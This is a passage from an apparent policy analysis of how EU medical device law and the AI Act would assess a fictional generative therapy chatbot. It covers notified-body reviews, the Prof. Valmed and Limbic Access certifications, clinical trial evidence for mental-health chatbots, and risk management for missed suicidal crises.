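Under Section 4.3 of Annex IX, a notified body can demand further tests or evidence. It also "shall carry out adequate physical or laboratory tests" or ask the manufacturer to carry them out. Even where this duty applies, the notified body can therefore fulfil it by asking the manufacturer to run the tests, without opening the app itself.

It is unclear whether the duty in section 4.3 applies to a therapy app in class IIa or IIb. That section belongs to a chapter written for class III devices and certain class IIb implants. For sampled devices in the lower classes, Annex IX refers only to sections 4.4 to 4.8, which cover the clinical evidence, but Article 52 refers to all of section 4. A notified body could rely on Article 52, or on its general right to any information it needs, to order tests, but it could also cite the narrower wording in Annex IX as a reason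 not to test.

Annex IX also provides for tests after certification. During the yearly audits, the notified body must carry out or request tests "where necessary" to check that the quality system works. During unannounced audits, which take place at least once every five years, it must test a sample of products against the technical documentation. These rules suit factories, where one item from a production line may differ from the next. Copies of an app are identical when they leave the developer, so it is more useful to compare the approved configuration with the one answering users on the day of the audit.

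Notified bodies do not publish how often they test software themselves. The public accounts of the two best-known certified chatbots, Prof. Valmed and Limbic Access, describe certifiers reviewing the developer's evidence, but neither mentions a certifier running its own tests. Nothing in Annex IX would stop a notified body from holding its own test conversations with a therapy app. This would require little equipment, but it would require people who could design realistic conversations and judge the replies.

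### From the clinical review to the certificate

Reviewers with clinical expertise examine the developer's clinical evaluation and decide whether its evidence is adequate. If necessary, they must bring in outside experts with current experience of the device or the illness. They also weigh the benefits against the risks and review the instructions and the plan for collecting data after sale. If the developer relies on data from another product that it considers equivalent, the reviewers must judge whether those data are suitable.

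One sentence in section 4.5 comes close to requiring a check of individual claims. For any feature the manufacturer presents as innovative, and for any new medical use, the notified body must assess how far "specific claims are supported by specific pre-clinical and clinical data" and by the risk analysis. The developer of a generative therapy chatbot could hardly deny that its product is new, so a strict assessor would have good grounds to ask where the eight-week figure comes from.

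The reviewers record their conclusions in the clinical evaluation assessment report. They can also set milestones at which the developer must submit new evidence. A notified body can therefore certify an app while some questions about it remain open, and a user would have no easy way of knowing which ones.

The report goes to the developer, and the public normally doesn't see it. Manufacturers of class III devices and implants must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but makers of therapy apps in class IIa or IIb don't have to.

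If the decision is favourable, the notified body issues a certificate for the quality management system, valid for up to five years. The certificate identifies the devices or groups of devices it covers and their class. It must also state the intended purpose of class IIb devices, but it need not do so for class IIa. The fictional chatbot's class IIa certificate might therefore not show whether the notified body had accepted, or even seen, the claim about symptoms.

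### Claims in advertising

Outside the file, the main rule on what a developer may claim is Article 7 of the MDR, the ban on misleading users. It applies to names and pictures as well as text, and it prohibits:

- attributing functions or properties to the device that it does not have
- creating a false impression about treatment or diagnosis
- failing to mention a likely risk of using the device as intended
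- suggesting uses outside the intended purpose that went through the conformity assessment.

The last item matters most when a developer claims more for the product elsewhere than in the file. If the fictional chatbot's certificate covered only mild and moderate depression, an app-store page that recommended it to people in a suicidal crisis would probably break Article 7. The page would also be evidence that the developer had chosen too low a risk class.

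The competent authorities enforce the article, and each member state sets its own penalties. Nobody has to approve an app-store description in advance. A notified body may come across a misleading one and question the developer, but Annex IX does not require it to monitor advertising. An authority usually has to notice the text itself or receive a complaint before it acts. In some countries, including Germany, competitors and consumer groups can also sue under national unfair competition law. A German court heard the dispute between Brain Products and BioSemi.

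An app-store page can change in minutes, and a developer can show different advertisements to different users. An authority also needs evidence to prove a claim is misleading. It can compare "reduces symptoms in eight weeks" with trial data in the file, but "always improving" is so vague that it would be hard to disprove.

### Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed, the chatbot for clinicians, received its class IIb certificate in March 2025, and its founders have described the process in more detail than most manufacturers do. Hardian Health, a consultancy that hosted a webinar with them, reports in *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device* that the notified body was MDC and the process took 18 months. Vera Rödel, one of the founders, recalled having to convince MDC that the approach made sense, because there was no earlier example to follow.

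The system searches a closed library of 2.5 million medical documents and the research databases PubMed and Cochrane, then uses an OpenAI model to summarise what it finds. The manufacturer treated the model as "software of unknown provenance", a term for ready-made software whose development the manufacturer cannot fully document. MDC certified the product even though the manufacturer had not built its central component and could not inspect it. The manufacturer based its case for certification on the library, the controls around the model and the test results.

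It tested the system in three phases:

1. It asked hundreds of questions several times each, to see whether the answers were consistent.
2. It compared the system with board-certified specialists in several fields.
3. It had medical professionals from different backgrounds, including general practitioners, try it out.

The tests covered about 900 questions and produced a "safety index" of 0.26, which Hardian interprets as a very low risk of harm if someone followed the advice directly. The account gives neither the scale nor the threshold for this index, so an outsider cannot check that interpretation. The tests also could not rule out rare dangerous answers. Even if none of 900 independent questions had produced one, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 300, at 95% confidence.

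VDE, a German technology organisation, did much of the preparation. According to VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025), its health unit helped create the quality management system and technical documentation, while a testing centre it founded with the state of Hesse developed the software and checked its quality. The centre's tests may have been rigorous, but it was testing its own software. The independent part was MDC's review, which is not public.

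Public descriptions differ on which model the product uses. Hardian calls it "GPT 4.0", while Aguilar (2025), in *Europe certified a medical LLM tool*, names GPT-4o, a different model. Aguilar also noticed that the product's website disclaimed responsibility for the accuracy of its medical advice, which is unusual for a medical device.

A later randomised trial tested whether Prof. Valmed helped physicians diagnose rheumatic diseases in written cases. Physicians who used it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, against 35.0% for those who worked conventionally, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*. The difference was not statistically significant. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the tool reduced the time spent on each case. The trial covered only one specialty, and a tool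 for finding information can be useful without improving diagnoses. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a class IIb certificate as proof that a product improves clinicians' decisions.

A therapy chatbot would be harder to assess than Prof. Valmed. A doctor can open the cited guideline and reject a poor answer, but a depressed person has no such document to check a reply about hopelessness against. Testing a chatbot on 900 separate questions would also reveal little about how it behaves in the third week of a conversation.

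### Limbic Access

Limbic Access is closer to an AI therapy app, although it does not provide therapy. People who refer themselves to NHS talking therapies in England answer its questions, and it prepares a report for the clinician. It obtained a class IIa UKCA mark in Britain in January 2023. According to Med-Tech News' *Limbic achieves UKCA mark for mental health assessment software*, it had previously held a class I mark, so it moved from self-certification to outside assessment.

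Carrington (2023) announced the certification on behalf of the developer in *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*, claiming that the chatbot classifies eight common mental health disorders with 93% accuracy. The article adds that SGS, the certifier, reviewed evidence from more than 60,000 referrals and found improvements over telephone calls and online forms, including 45% fewer changes of treatment and 18% fewer people dropping out.

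The announcement does not define accuracy, and the significance of the 93% figure depends on the definition. Suppose each patient has exactly one of the eight disorders, and the software answers yes or no for each. A program that always answered no would be right on seven of the eight, or 87.5%, so 93% would be a modest improvement. If accuracy instead means naming the right disorder out of eight, 93% is impressive. The findings that Carrington attributes to SGS concern waiting times, treatment changes and similar outcomes, so it is unclear whether SGS checked the 93% figure.

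NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments and technologies, later assessed Limbic Access for collecting information before a clinician's assessment. NICE's *Information about the technologies* excludes from that assessment the software's suggestions about which disorder a patient might have, because the service's manual requires a full assessment by a clinician first. It also describes a rival triage chatbot from Wysa that holds only a class I mark. Both products collect symptom scores and flag patients for clinicians, but only Limbic's needed an outside assessor.

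### No known certificate for a generative therapy chatbot

As of December 2026, no generative chatbot that treats a mental health condition is publicly known to have a CE marking under the MDR. Manufacturers don't have to announce their certificates, so one could exist without publicity, but a developer would have a strong reason to advertise being first. *Limbic* (2026), a profile published in February by the non-profit One Mind, describes Limbic's product as the only AI mental health chatbot approved as a class II device.

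Certified mental health apps of other kinds are common. According to slides from the Psychotherapeutenkammer Berlin, the city's professional chamber for psychotherapists, German doctors and psychotherapists could prescribe 78 apps in February 2026. Thirty were for psychotherapy, and only two of those used AI. Notified bodies have also certified other products built on language models. Tandem Health announced a class IIa certificate for software that helps clinicians code their records (*Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*) and later obtained another for a program that writes medical notes. Like Prof. Valmed, both products are for professionals, who can correct a mistake before it reaches a patient.

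### How long it takes and how often it fails

The EU had 52 notified bodies for medical devices in February 2026. According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, they had received 31,902 applications since the MDR's system began, refused 989 and issued about 18,000 certificates. Scarlet NB, one of the newer bodies, specialises in software, according to Medtech Insight.

Notified bodies have refused about 3% of applications, but this is not the share of devices that failed, because the total includes applications still in progress, changes to existing certificates and applications that manufacturers withdrew, perhaps expecting a refusal. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of official data released in August 2025, lists the main reasons for refusal as incomplete applications (39%) and devices outside the notified body's designation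 (26%). A notified body can refuse an application for either reason without finding that the product is unsafe or that a claim is false.

Applications are still growing faster than certificates. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows that members of this association of notified bodies recorded about 5,000 more applications and 4,300 more certificates in 2025. For a certificate covering only the quality system, the usual kind for classes IIa and IIb, 51% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months from when the contract was signed, and 36% took 6 to 12 months, according to IPN. On average, the manufacturer accounted for 58% of the time and the notified body for 42%.

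New uniform rules will apply from 25 February 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) responds to large differences between notified bodies in their prices, speed and methods of renewing certificates. It sets these maximum times:

| Stage | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Application review and contract | 30 days |
| Audit of the quality management system | 120 days |
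| Review of the product's file, normally in parallel with the audit | 90 days |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days |

The notified body will have at most 140 days of its own time between contract and certificate. It now takes roughly 165 to 230 days, or 42% of a process lasting 13 to 18 months, so the limits require faster work but not radical change. The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions, up to four times during the audit and four times during the file review, with some exceptions. After that, the notified body can still ask questions, but the clock keeps running. A missed deadline is not in itself a valid reason to refuse a certificate.

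Notified bodies will also have to give itemised price estimates and publish yearly reports on their times and costs. For changes to certified products, they will have 30 days to decide whether further assessment is needed and 90 days to carry it out. When they renew a certificate, they will focus on what has changed and on data from the market, without repeating the original assessment.

None of this requires more or better tests. Ninety days and four rounds of questions may be barely enough for an unfamiliar product such as a therapy chatbot, and an assessor still learning how to examine one will have less time to do so. The yearly reports will let developers compare notified bodies by speed and price, but will not show patients which body examines claims most thoroughly.

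### What the AI Act will add

From 2 August 2028, therapy apps that need a notified body under the MDR must also meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026), an article published by RAPS, describes the two laws as complementary, with the AI Act's general framework added to the MDR's focus on patient safety. Four of the requirements would affect a therapy chatbot most:

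- **Data governance.** Data for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people who will use the system. The developer must also look for biases that could affect their health.
- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events, so that someone can later trace what went wrong.
- **Human oversight.** The design must let people understand the system's limits, monitor it and stop it.
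- **Accuracy and robustness.** The system must perform consistently throughout its life and withstand errors and attempts at manipulation.

Human oversight will be the most difficult of these requirements for an app whose conversations no clinician reads. A person in crisis is poorly placed to supervise the software counselling them, which weakens any argument that users provide oversight because they can close the app at any time. Data governance is also difficult because the developer probably never saw the base model's training data. The AI Act requires the developer and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs.

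The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to medical devices because the MDR is in Section A of the Act's Annex I. For products covered by the laws in Section B, the EU must first write the requirements into those laws. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the MDR to Section B to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the start date for AI in regulated products by a year but left the MDR in Section A. The main argument for keeping it there is that the MDR has no specific rules on training data, automatic logs or human oversight, so a move to Section B would have left a gap until the EU wrote them.

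The notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so a developer will not need a second certifier. The authorities must first have confirmed that the notified body has the necessary independence and expertise in AI. Developers can combine the documentation for both laws in one file.

The AI Act will give the notified body stronger testing powers than the MDR does. If the developer's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Where relevant, it can have full access to the training and testing data. If all other means prove insufficient, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters. The developer of a chatbot built on another company's model may be unable to grant that access.

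These requirements will apply to apps already on the market before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A developer who gets an MDR certificate in 2027 could therefore sell the same version for some time without anyone checking it against the AI Act.

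## Checking the claim that the app relieves symptoms

The fictional chatbot's developer claims that the app reduces depression symptoms in eight weeks. Under the MDR, the developer must support this claim in its clinical evaluation, a continuing assessment of clinical data on the device.

### What the MDR accepts as evidence

The developer is the first to decide how much evidence is enough. Article 61, in the MDR's chapter on *Clinical Evaluation and Clinical Investigations* (2017), requires manufacturers to "specify and justify" the level they consider necessary, which must suit the device and its intended purpose. Under Annex XIV, they must write a plan that states the expected benefits for patients and the outcomes they will measure. They then evaluate the scientific literature, all available studies of the device in people, and any alternative treatments.

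The MDR requires a new trial only for implants and class III devices, with some exceptions. The fictional chatbot would probably be in class IIa or IIb, so no rule automatically requires a trial.

Article 61 also lets a manufacturer rely on non-clinical tests alone if it can show that clinical data would not be appropriate. It must base this argument on its risk analysis, the device's interaction with the body and what it claims the device does. A developer that promises relief from depression could hardly use this exception, because tests without patients cannot show whether the app relieves depression. Conversations with simulated patients would not count as clinical data, since the MDR's definition covers only information from real use of the device or an equivalent one.

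### Three kinds of evidence for software

The most specific advice for software is in MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), or MDCG 2020-1. It is not legally binding, but notified bodies generally follow such guidance. MDCG 2020-1 describes three kinds of evidence.

The first is a valid clinical association, a well-founded link between the software's output and the patient's condition. The manufacturer of a program that detects irregular heartbeats from digital stethoscope sounds, for example, must show that abnormal sounds are associated with irregular rhythms. A therapy chatbot's output is conversation, so its developer would probably cite research on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. That research is extensive, but it covers CBT delivered through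 therapists, workbooks and structured online courses. It doesn't show that a language model's unscripted replies amount to CBT.

One of the guidance's examples has a similar gap. A fictional app measures sleep quality and also predicts whether a breathing treatment for sleep apnoea will succeed. Published research supports the link between sleep quality and well-being but not the prediction, so the manufacturer has to produce new data to support the prediction.

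Technical performance means that the software generates its intended output accurately, reliably and precisely. This is easy to define for a program that measures an organ on a scan. But a chatbot has many acceptable replies to "I can't see the point any more", so the developer must first decide what counts as a good one, then have people or software score many replies to the same message. The guidance lists measures such as "limit of detection", which suit laboratory tests much better than conversations.

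The third kind is clinical performance, the software's ability to produce clinically relevant results when used by the intended patients under the intended conditions. For the fictional chatbot, this means fewer symptoms in adults with mild to moderate depression who use the app at home, without a clinician. If software affects outcomes such as the success of treatment, a study that follows new patients "may be required". A therapy chatbot closely fits that description, but the word "may" leaves the decision to the developer and the notified body.

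The guidance also allows some software to show its value through usability and reliable operation alone, but only if its maker claims no measurable benefit to patients. An app that is claimed to relieve symptoms therefore doesn't qualify. Each claimed benefit "should be assessed individually", with its own evidence, so a reviewer who follows this advice would not accept good data on user satisfaction as support for a claim about depression.

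MDCG suggests judging whether the evidence is sufficient by asking about its amount and quality. The questions include whether the data cover the stated patients and claims, whether the study's design and statistics suit its purpose, and whether anyone had a conflict of interest. The guidance sets no minimum number of patients or size of benefit, so two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same trial.

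### Using another chatbot's data

A developer without its own trial may try to rely on data from a competitor's product. The MDR allows this if the devices are equivalent in technical, biological and clinical characteristics, as the MDCG explains in separate guidance, MDCG 2020-5. According to a consultancy's summary, OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-5* (2026), any differences must have no clinically significant effect. Data on a product that is similar but not equivalent can still help describe the current standard of care.

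The biological comparison is easy for software because it doesn't touch the patient's body. Two chatbots could also match clinically if both are for adults with the same severity of depression who use them alone. The technical comparison is harder because it includes the algorithms. According to Johner Institute's *MDCG 2020-5*, the code can differ, but the algorithm's functional principle, clinical performance and intended purpose must be equivalent.

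Language models from different companies arguably share a functional principle, since they all predict the next token, but by that standard nearly every generative chatbot would be equivalent to every other. The standard also leaves out large differences in behaviour, such as the gap between the two base models in Sword Health's crisis tests.

The requirement to show similar clinical performance is the more serious obstacle. To show that its chatbot relieves depression as well as a competitor's, a developer would need data on its own chatbot's effect, and with that data it would have little need for the competitor's. Two chatbots built on different base models could be equivalent, but a notified body should not accept that they are without a direct comparison in patients.

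A manufacturer claiming equivalence must also have "sufficient levels of access" to the other device's data under Annex XIV, as MDCG (2023) notes. A competitor has little reason to share its system prompt or trial records. For class III devices, the manufacturer normally needs a contract that gives it continuing access to the competitor's technical documentation. Lower classes don't require a contract, but a journal article would rarely describe a chatbot in enough detail to justify a claim of equivalence.

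### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College in the United States. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned the participants to use Therabot or join a waitlist.

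The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four weeks. About 95% of the Therabot group used it, and they sent an average of 260 messages over roughly six hours in total.

After eight weeks, average scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot users and by 4.2 points among people on the waitlist, who did not have the chatbot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) highlighted a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, which compares users with themselves at the start of the trial. Because the waitlist group improved more than half as much as the users did, a developer who advertised the 51% as the app's effect would make that effect look about twice as large as it was.

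Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers often convert the results to an effect size to compare them. They usually divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If app users score three points lower on average than the comparison group and the standard deviation is six, the effect size is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the app users would then be doing better than the average person in the comparison group. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

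The published effect sizes for Therabot were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. These are large for any psychological treatment. However, dividing the simple difference of 3.7 points in depression by a standard deviation of about six gives only about 0.6. The published figures probably come from a statistical model that handles the data differently. A notified body could ask for the raw data and the model before accepting the higher figure.

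Staff also had to intervene 15 times in the Therabot trial because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and correct 13 inappropriate replies from the chatbot, such as medical advice. That is roughly one intervention or correction for every four users. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by staff, while the fictional developer wants to sell one without supervision. Heinz and colleagues call for future trials with an active comparison, in which the other group also receives some form of help.

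### Why the comparison matters

A waitlist control group accounts for natural recovery and for people joining a trial when they feel especially bad. It does not rule out several other explanations for improvement. People who receive an app expect it to help, may get daily reminders, and know that somebody is interested in their progress. They also rate their own symptoms, knowing which group they are in.

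Waiting can make the comparison group do worse than it otherwise would. People who expect treatment in two months may put off seeking other help or changing their habits. Furukawa and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, combined trials of CBT for depression and found that people on waitlists did worse than people who received no treatment and weren't waiting for any. An active comparison, such as a workbook or another program, removes some of the app group's advantages by giving both groups something to do and a reason to hope they will improve.

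Three trials published in 2026 included tougher comparisons. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues) tested Limbic Care, a therapy app from the company behind Limbic Access. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues) tested the chatbot Kai. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues) compared the app ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT.

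| Chatbot | Participants | Length | Comparison | Result for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with a disorder or at high risk of one | 8 weeks, with prompts for the first 4 | Waitlist | 3.7 points better |
| Limbic Care | 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores | 6 weeks | Digital CBT workbook | No difference found |
| Kai | 995 distressed university students in Israel | 12 weeks | Waitlist and group therapy | 2.0 points better than the waitlist |
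| ChatMind | 147 English-speaking adults, none in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | ChatGPT and no treatment | Effect size of 0.47 against no treatment, no difference found from ChatGPT |

A trial compared Limbic Care's chatbot app with a workbook containing the same CBT course. App users opened the app 2.4 times as often as the other group opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression improved by about the same amount in both groups. The chatbot therefore increased use but not symptom relief. The trial could not show how much either product helped, because no group went untreated.

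McFadyen and colleagues also report that people who chose the app's guided sessions had a larger fall in anxiety. Those people may have been more motivated to begin with, and the researchers present the result only as a hypothesis for later studies. The finding would be weak support for a claim in a technical file.

Kai provides the strongest recent evidence for a generative chatbot, at least for anxiety. Its users' anxiety scores ended 2.17 points lower than those of students in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than those of students on the waitlist. Group therapy therefore did no more for anxiety than waiting did, so outperforming it is weaker evidence for Kai than outperforming a therapy that worked.

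For depression, the advantage over the waitlist was 2 points on a 27-point scale. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to cover the same trial, reports that among students who started in the clinical range for depression, 46.5% of chatbot users had moved below the cut-off by the end, compared with 26.4% in group therapy. Someone just above a cut-off can cross it with a small improvement, so a reviewer would want to see both the average change and the share who crossed. The MDR defines a clinical benefit as a "meaningful" outcome for patients, and a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter to them.

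ChatMind, a specialised app, reduced scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire compared with no treatment, but by almost the same amount as ChatGPT, which was not built for therapy. Kuta and colleagues designed their pilot trial to detect only a very large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. On a second depression questionnaire, neither chatbot did significantly better than no treatment. A developer who could choose between the questionnaires after seeing the results could report whichever one showed a benefit, so reviewers need to know which outcome the researchers named in advance.

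### What the combined trials show

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials of chatbots that generate some or all of their replies. The average effect size was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.59. For depression alone it was 0.49. Results varied so widely that the researchers estimated the true effect in a new, similar setting could lie anywhere from −0.85, a substantial harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit.

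Many of the trials also had little to do with treating depression. One involved patients about to have knee surgery, and another people learning English. Chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support did better than those built around tasks and exercises, which had an average effect close to zero. If that pattern holds, it would weaken the case for developers who base their claims on CBT exercises, but the groups were small and their studies differed in many other ways.

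None of the 14 trials had a low risk of bias, and five had a high risk. The researchers also found signs that significant results were more likely to be published, though correcting for this did not lower the average.

Effects were about 0.2 larger against waitlists and other passive comparisons than against active ones, but with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among university students. In only three trials, chatbots had an effect of about 0.41 on depression against waitlists or other low-intensity comparisons. Two further trials found no reliable advantage for MYLO, a rule-based chatbot, over a version of ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s. Those results are too uncertain to show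 that the two programs work equally well, and neither is generative.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety, but here too most of the trials, eight of ten, tested older chatbots that select prewritten replies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of 21 studies in adolescents and young adults, found an average effect of 0.35 on distress in general.

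These reviews make it plausible that a well-designed chatbot can relieve depression modestly, at least compared with waiting. Results vary too much between products for the reviews to support a claim about any one app. They are mainly useful to a notified body as a check on a developer's results. If a developer reports an effect of 1.2, the body's assessors should look for an explanation in the trial's design before crediting the chatbot.

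### How many apps have evidence for their claims

Most apps have no trial to examine. *Using science to sell apps* (Larsen et al., 2019) studied the app-store descriptions of 73 leading mental health apps. It found that 64% of the descriptions claimed the app could diagnose a condition or improve symptoms, mood or self-management. The descriptions most often supported such claims with scientific language, but only one cited a published study. The researchers found no supporting evidence for a third of the specific techniques they looked up.

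In *The Digital Psychiatrist*, published the same year, Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik searched for research on 293 apps for anxiety and depression. They found published studies of effectiveness for about 3% of them, mostly by people involved in developing the apps.

Both counts predate generative chatbots, and comparable figures for the current market are scarce. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* (Palmer and Schwan, 2025) puts the number of AI-based mental health apps at about 20,000 in 2021 and cites a review that found developers often promote chatbots without empirical evidence. By March 2025, Zhang and colleagues had found only 26 studies of generative chatbots that measured mental health outcomes, and several of those tested ChatGPT or companion apps. The figures cover different sets of products, but the gap is so wide that few of today's therapy chatbots can have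 a trial of their own.

Some developers publish figures that look like trial results but lack a comparison group. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, Slingshot AI reported that over ten weeks 72% of users of its app Ash became less lonely and 75% felt more socially connected. The slides gave no figures for people who did not use the app. They also quoted a notice that Ash "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders", so the company was not offering the numbers as proof of treatment. A developer that claims its app treats depression would need stronger evidence in the EU.

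### The fictional chatbot's file

The claim "reduces symptoms in eight weeks" could mean only that users' scores fall, but most readers will understand it to mean that the app causes the improvement. A reviewer should ask the developer for a more precise claim, such as an average difference in PHQ-9 scores between app users and people given a workbook.

A convincing trial for that version would enrol adults with mild to moderate depression and randomly give them the app or the workbook. It would test the app as the developer intends to sell it, with no more human supervision than customers will get. The researchers would register the trial before it began, name the PHQ-9 score at week eight as the main outcome, and analyse the results of everyone they had randomised. They would also record harms, since an average improvement can hide users who got worse.

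The number of participants a trial needs depends on how large an effect the developer expects. Detecting an effect of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 63 people in each group, and an effect of 0.3 takes about 175. The smaller effect is more realistic against an active comparison. If a quarter of the participants dropped out, the developer would have to recruit more than 460 people. This is feasible for an app that recruits online, as the trials of Limbic Care and Kai show, but it is expensive for a small company.

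If the developer has run such a trial, the reviewers can check much of it without leaving their desks:

| Question | Document | What the reviewers can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers choose the main outcome in advance? | Registry entry and protocol | Whether the dates and outcomes match |
| Did they analyse the data as planned? | Analysis plan and trial report | Which methods they changed |
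| Are the reported results correct? | Raw data, if requested | Whether the same calculation gives the same answer |
| Did more people leave one group? | Participant records | How many left each group, and when |
| Did the trial use the product now up for certification? | Version history and system prompts | Whether the base model and instructions are the same |

Comparing a trial's paper with its registration can reveal details that a summary leaves out. McFadyen and colleagues describe the Limbic Care trial as pre-registered, but the registry entry is dated 10 June 2024, five days after they invited participants to start. They also disclose that they mistakenly admitted people who scored one point below the registered thresholds. Neither detail is likely to have changed the result much, since the trial found no advantage for the company's own product. If a trial had narrowly succeeded, though,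 a reviewer would want to know whether anyone had seen data before registering the outcome.

Other questions can't be answered from any document and need new data from patients. If many users stopped replying in week three, nobody can recover their week-eight scores, and statistical estimates depend on assumptions about why those users left. A trial that compared the app with a waitlist can't show whether it is better than a workbook. If staff read the conversations during the trial, the reviewers can't tell what would happen without that monitoring. They also can't tell from American volunteers how well the chatbot will treat depressed people who write to it in Polish.

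A notified body can refuse the claim, ask for a narrower one or require a new study before certification. It can also certify the app on condition that the developer collects more data. Conditional certification is reasonable for an open question such as whether the benefit lasts a year. It would be a poor choice if the developer had no controlled evidence of any benefit, because patients would be paying for an untested treatment with a CE marking.

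### Whether the app should have to beat other care

An app can pass a strict clinical evaluation and be certified even if it is no better than a free workbook, because the MDR requires a device's benefits to outweigh its risks but doesn't require it to be superior to other treatments. Critics can fairly object that this is too little for depression, for which effective therapies exist. Someone who uses a mediocre chatbot for eight weeks may miss out on better treatment during that time, and they couldn't learn of this risk from the CE marking.

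The usual reply is that the MDR is a safety law that keeps dangerous and useless products off the market. Health services and insurers decide which treatments are worth paying for, and Germany applies a separate test of benefit to the apps it reimburses. A rule that admitted only superior products would exclude apps that work about as well as existing care but reach more people. Palmer and Schwan argue that digital tools are promising because they offer access, and that they don't need to outperform human therapists. Parks and colleagues quote a patient whose alternative to a chatbot was "to receive nothing", so the relevant comparison for that patient is with no treatment.

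Article 61 also requires the developer to consider other treatments. Under MDCG 2020-1, the developer should weigh benefits and risks against the current state of medical practice, which for mild depression includes cheap self-help with few known risks. A chatbot that offers the same relief with a small chance of a dangerous reply could therefore have an unfavourable balance of benefits and risks, even if it works better than a waitlist.

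The reply is a persuasive defence of the MDR's threshold for selling a product, but it doesn't justify accepting weak evidence for the claim itself. A developer who says that an app reduces symptoms is making a causal claim, and a notified body can insist on a randomised comparison for that reason alone, whether or not the law requires superiority.

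## Checking the claim that the app is safe in a crisis

The fictional chatbot's developer also claims that the app recognises a suicidal crisis and directs the user to help. A trial large enough to show whether the app relieves depression would probably include too few crises to test this claim. Developers therefore have to support it mainly through risk management, the systematic search for ways a device could harm someone.

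### How risk management works

Annex I of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a device's life. They must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended use, so a developer can't ignore suicidal users by stating that the app is only for mild depression. They must also consider users' medical conditions and knowledge, which matters for an app that people use alone when unwell.

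Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, a standard that ISO (2019), the International Organization for Standardization, publishes for all medical devices, including software. The European edition is one of the harmonised standards that notified bodies normally accept. The process has four steps:

1. List the hazards and the events through which each could cause harm.
2. Estimate each risk from the probability of the harm and its severity.
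3. Reduce the risk.
4. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and check after sale whether the estimates were right.

To reduce risk, Annex I requires manufacturers to first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings. For a therapy chatbot, this means choosing a base model that handles crises well, then adding a safety filter, and finally telling users that the app is unsuitable for emergencies. A developer who offers only the warning has skipped the two more effective measures.

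The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Manufacturers write their own criteria, and the notified body has to decide whether they are reasonable.

### The entry for a missed crisis

Suppose the fictional app handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 1% of them contain signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the same share as in the random sample of conversations with Ash. The developer's entry for this hazard might look like this, with invented failure rates:

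| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot does not recognise that a user intends to die |
| Sequence of events | The user hints at a plan, the chatbot takes this for low mood and continues with a thought exercise, and the user does not seek help |
| Possible harm | Serious injury or death |
| Severity | Highest level |
| Frequency before controls | 100 missed disclosures a month (10% of 1,000) |
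| Controls | A base model and system prompt that do well in crisis tests, a separate safety filter, a permanent crisis-line button, and a warning about emergencies |
| Frequency after controls | 10 missed disclosures a month (1% of 1,000) |
| Remaining risk | Acceptable only if the app's benefits outweigh it |

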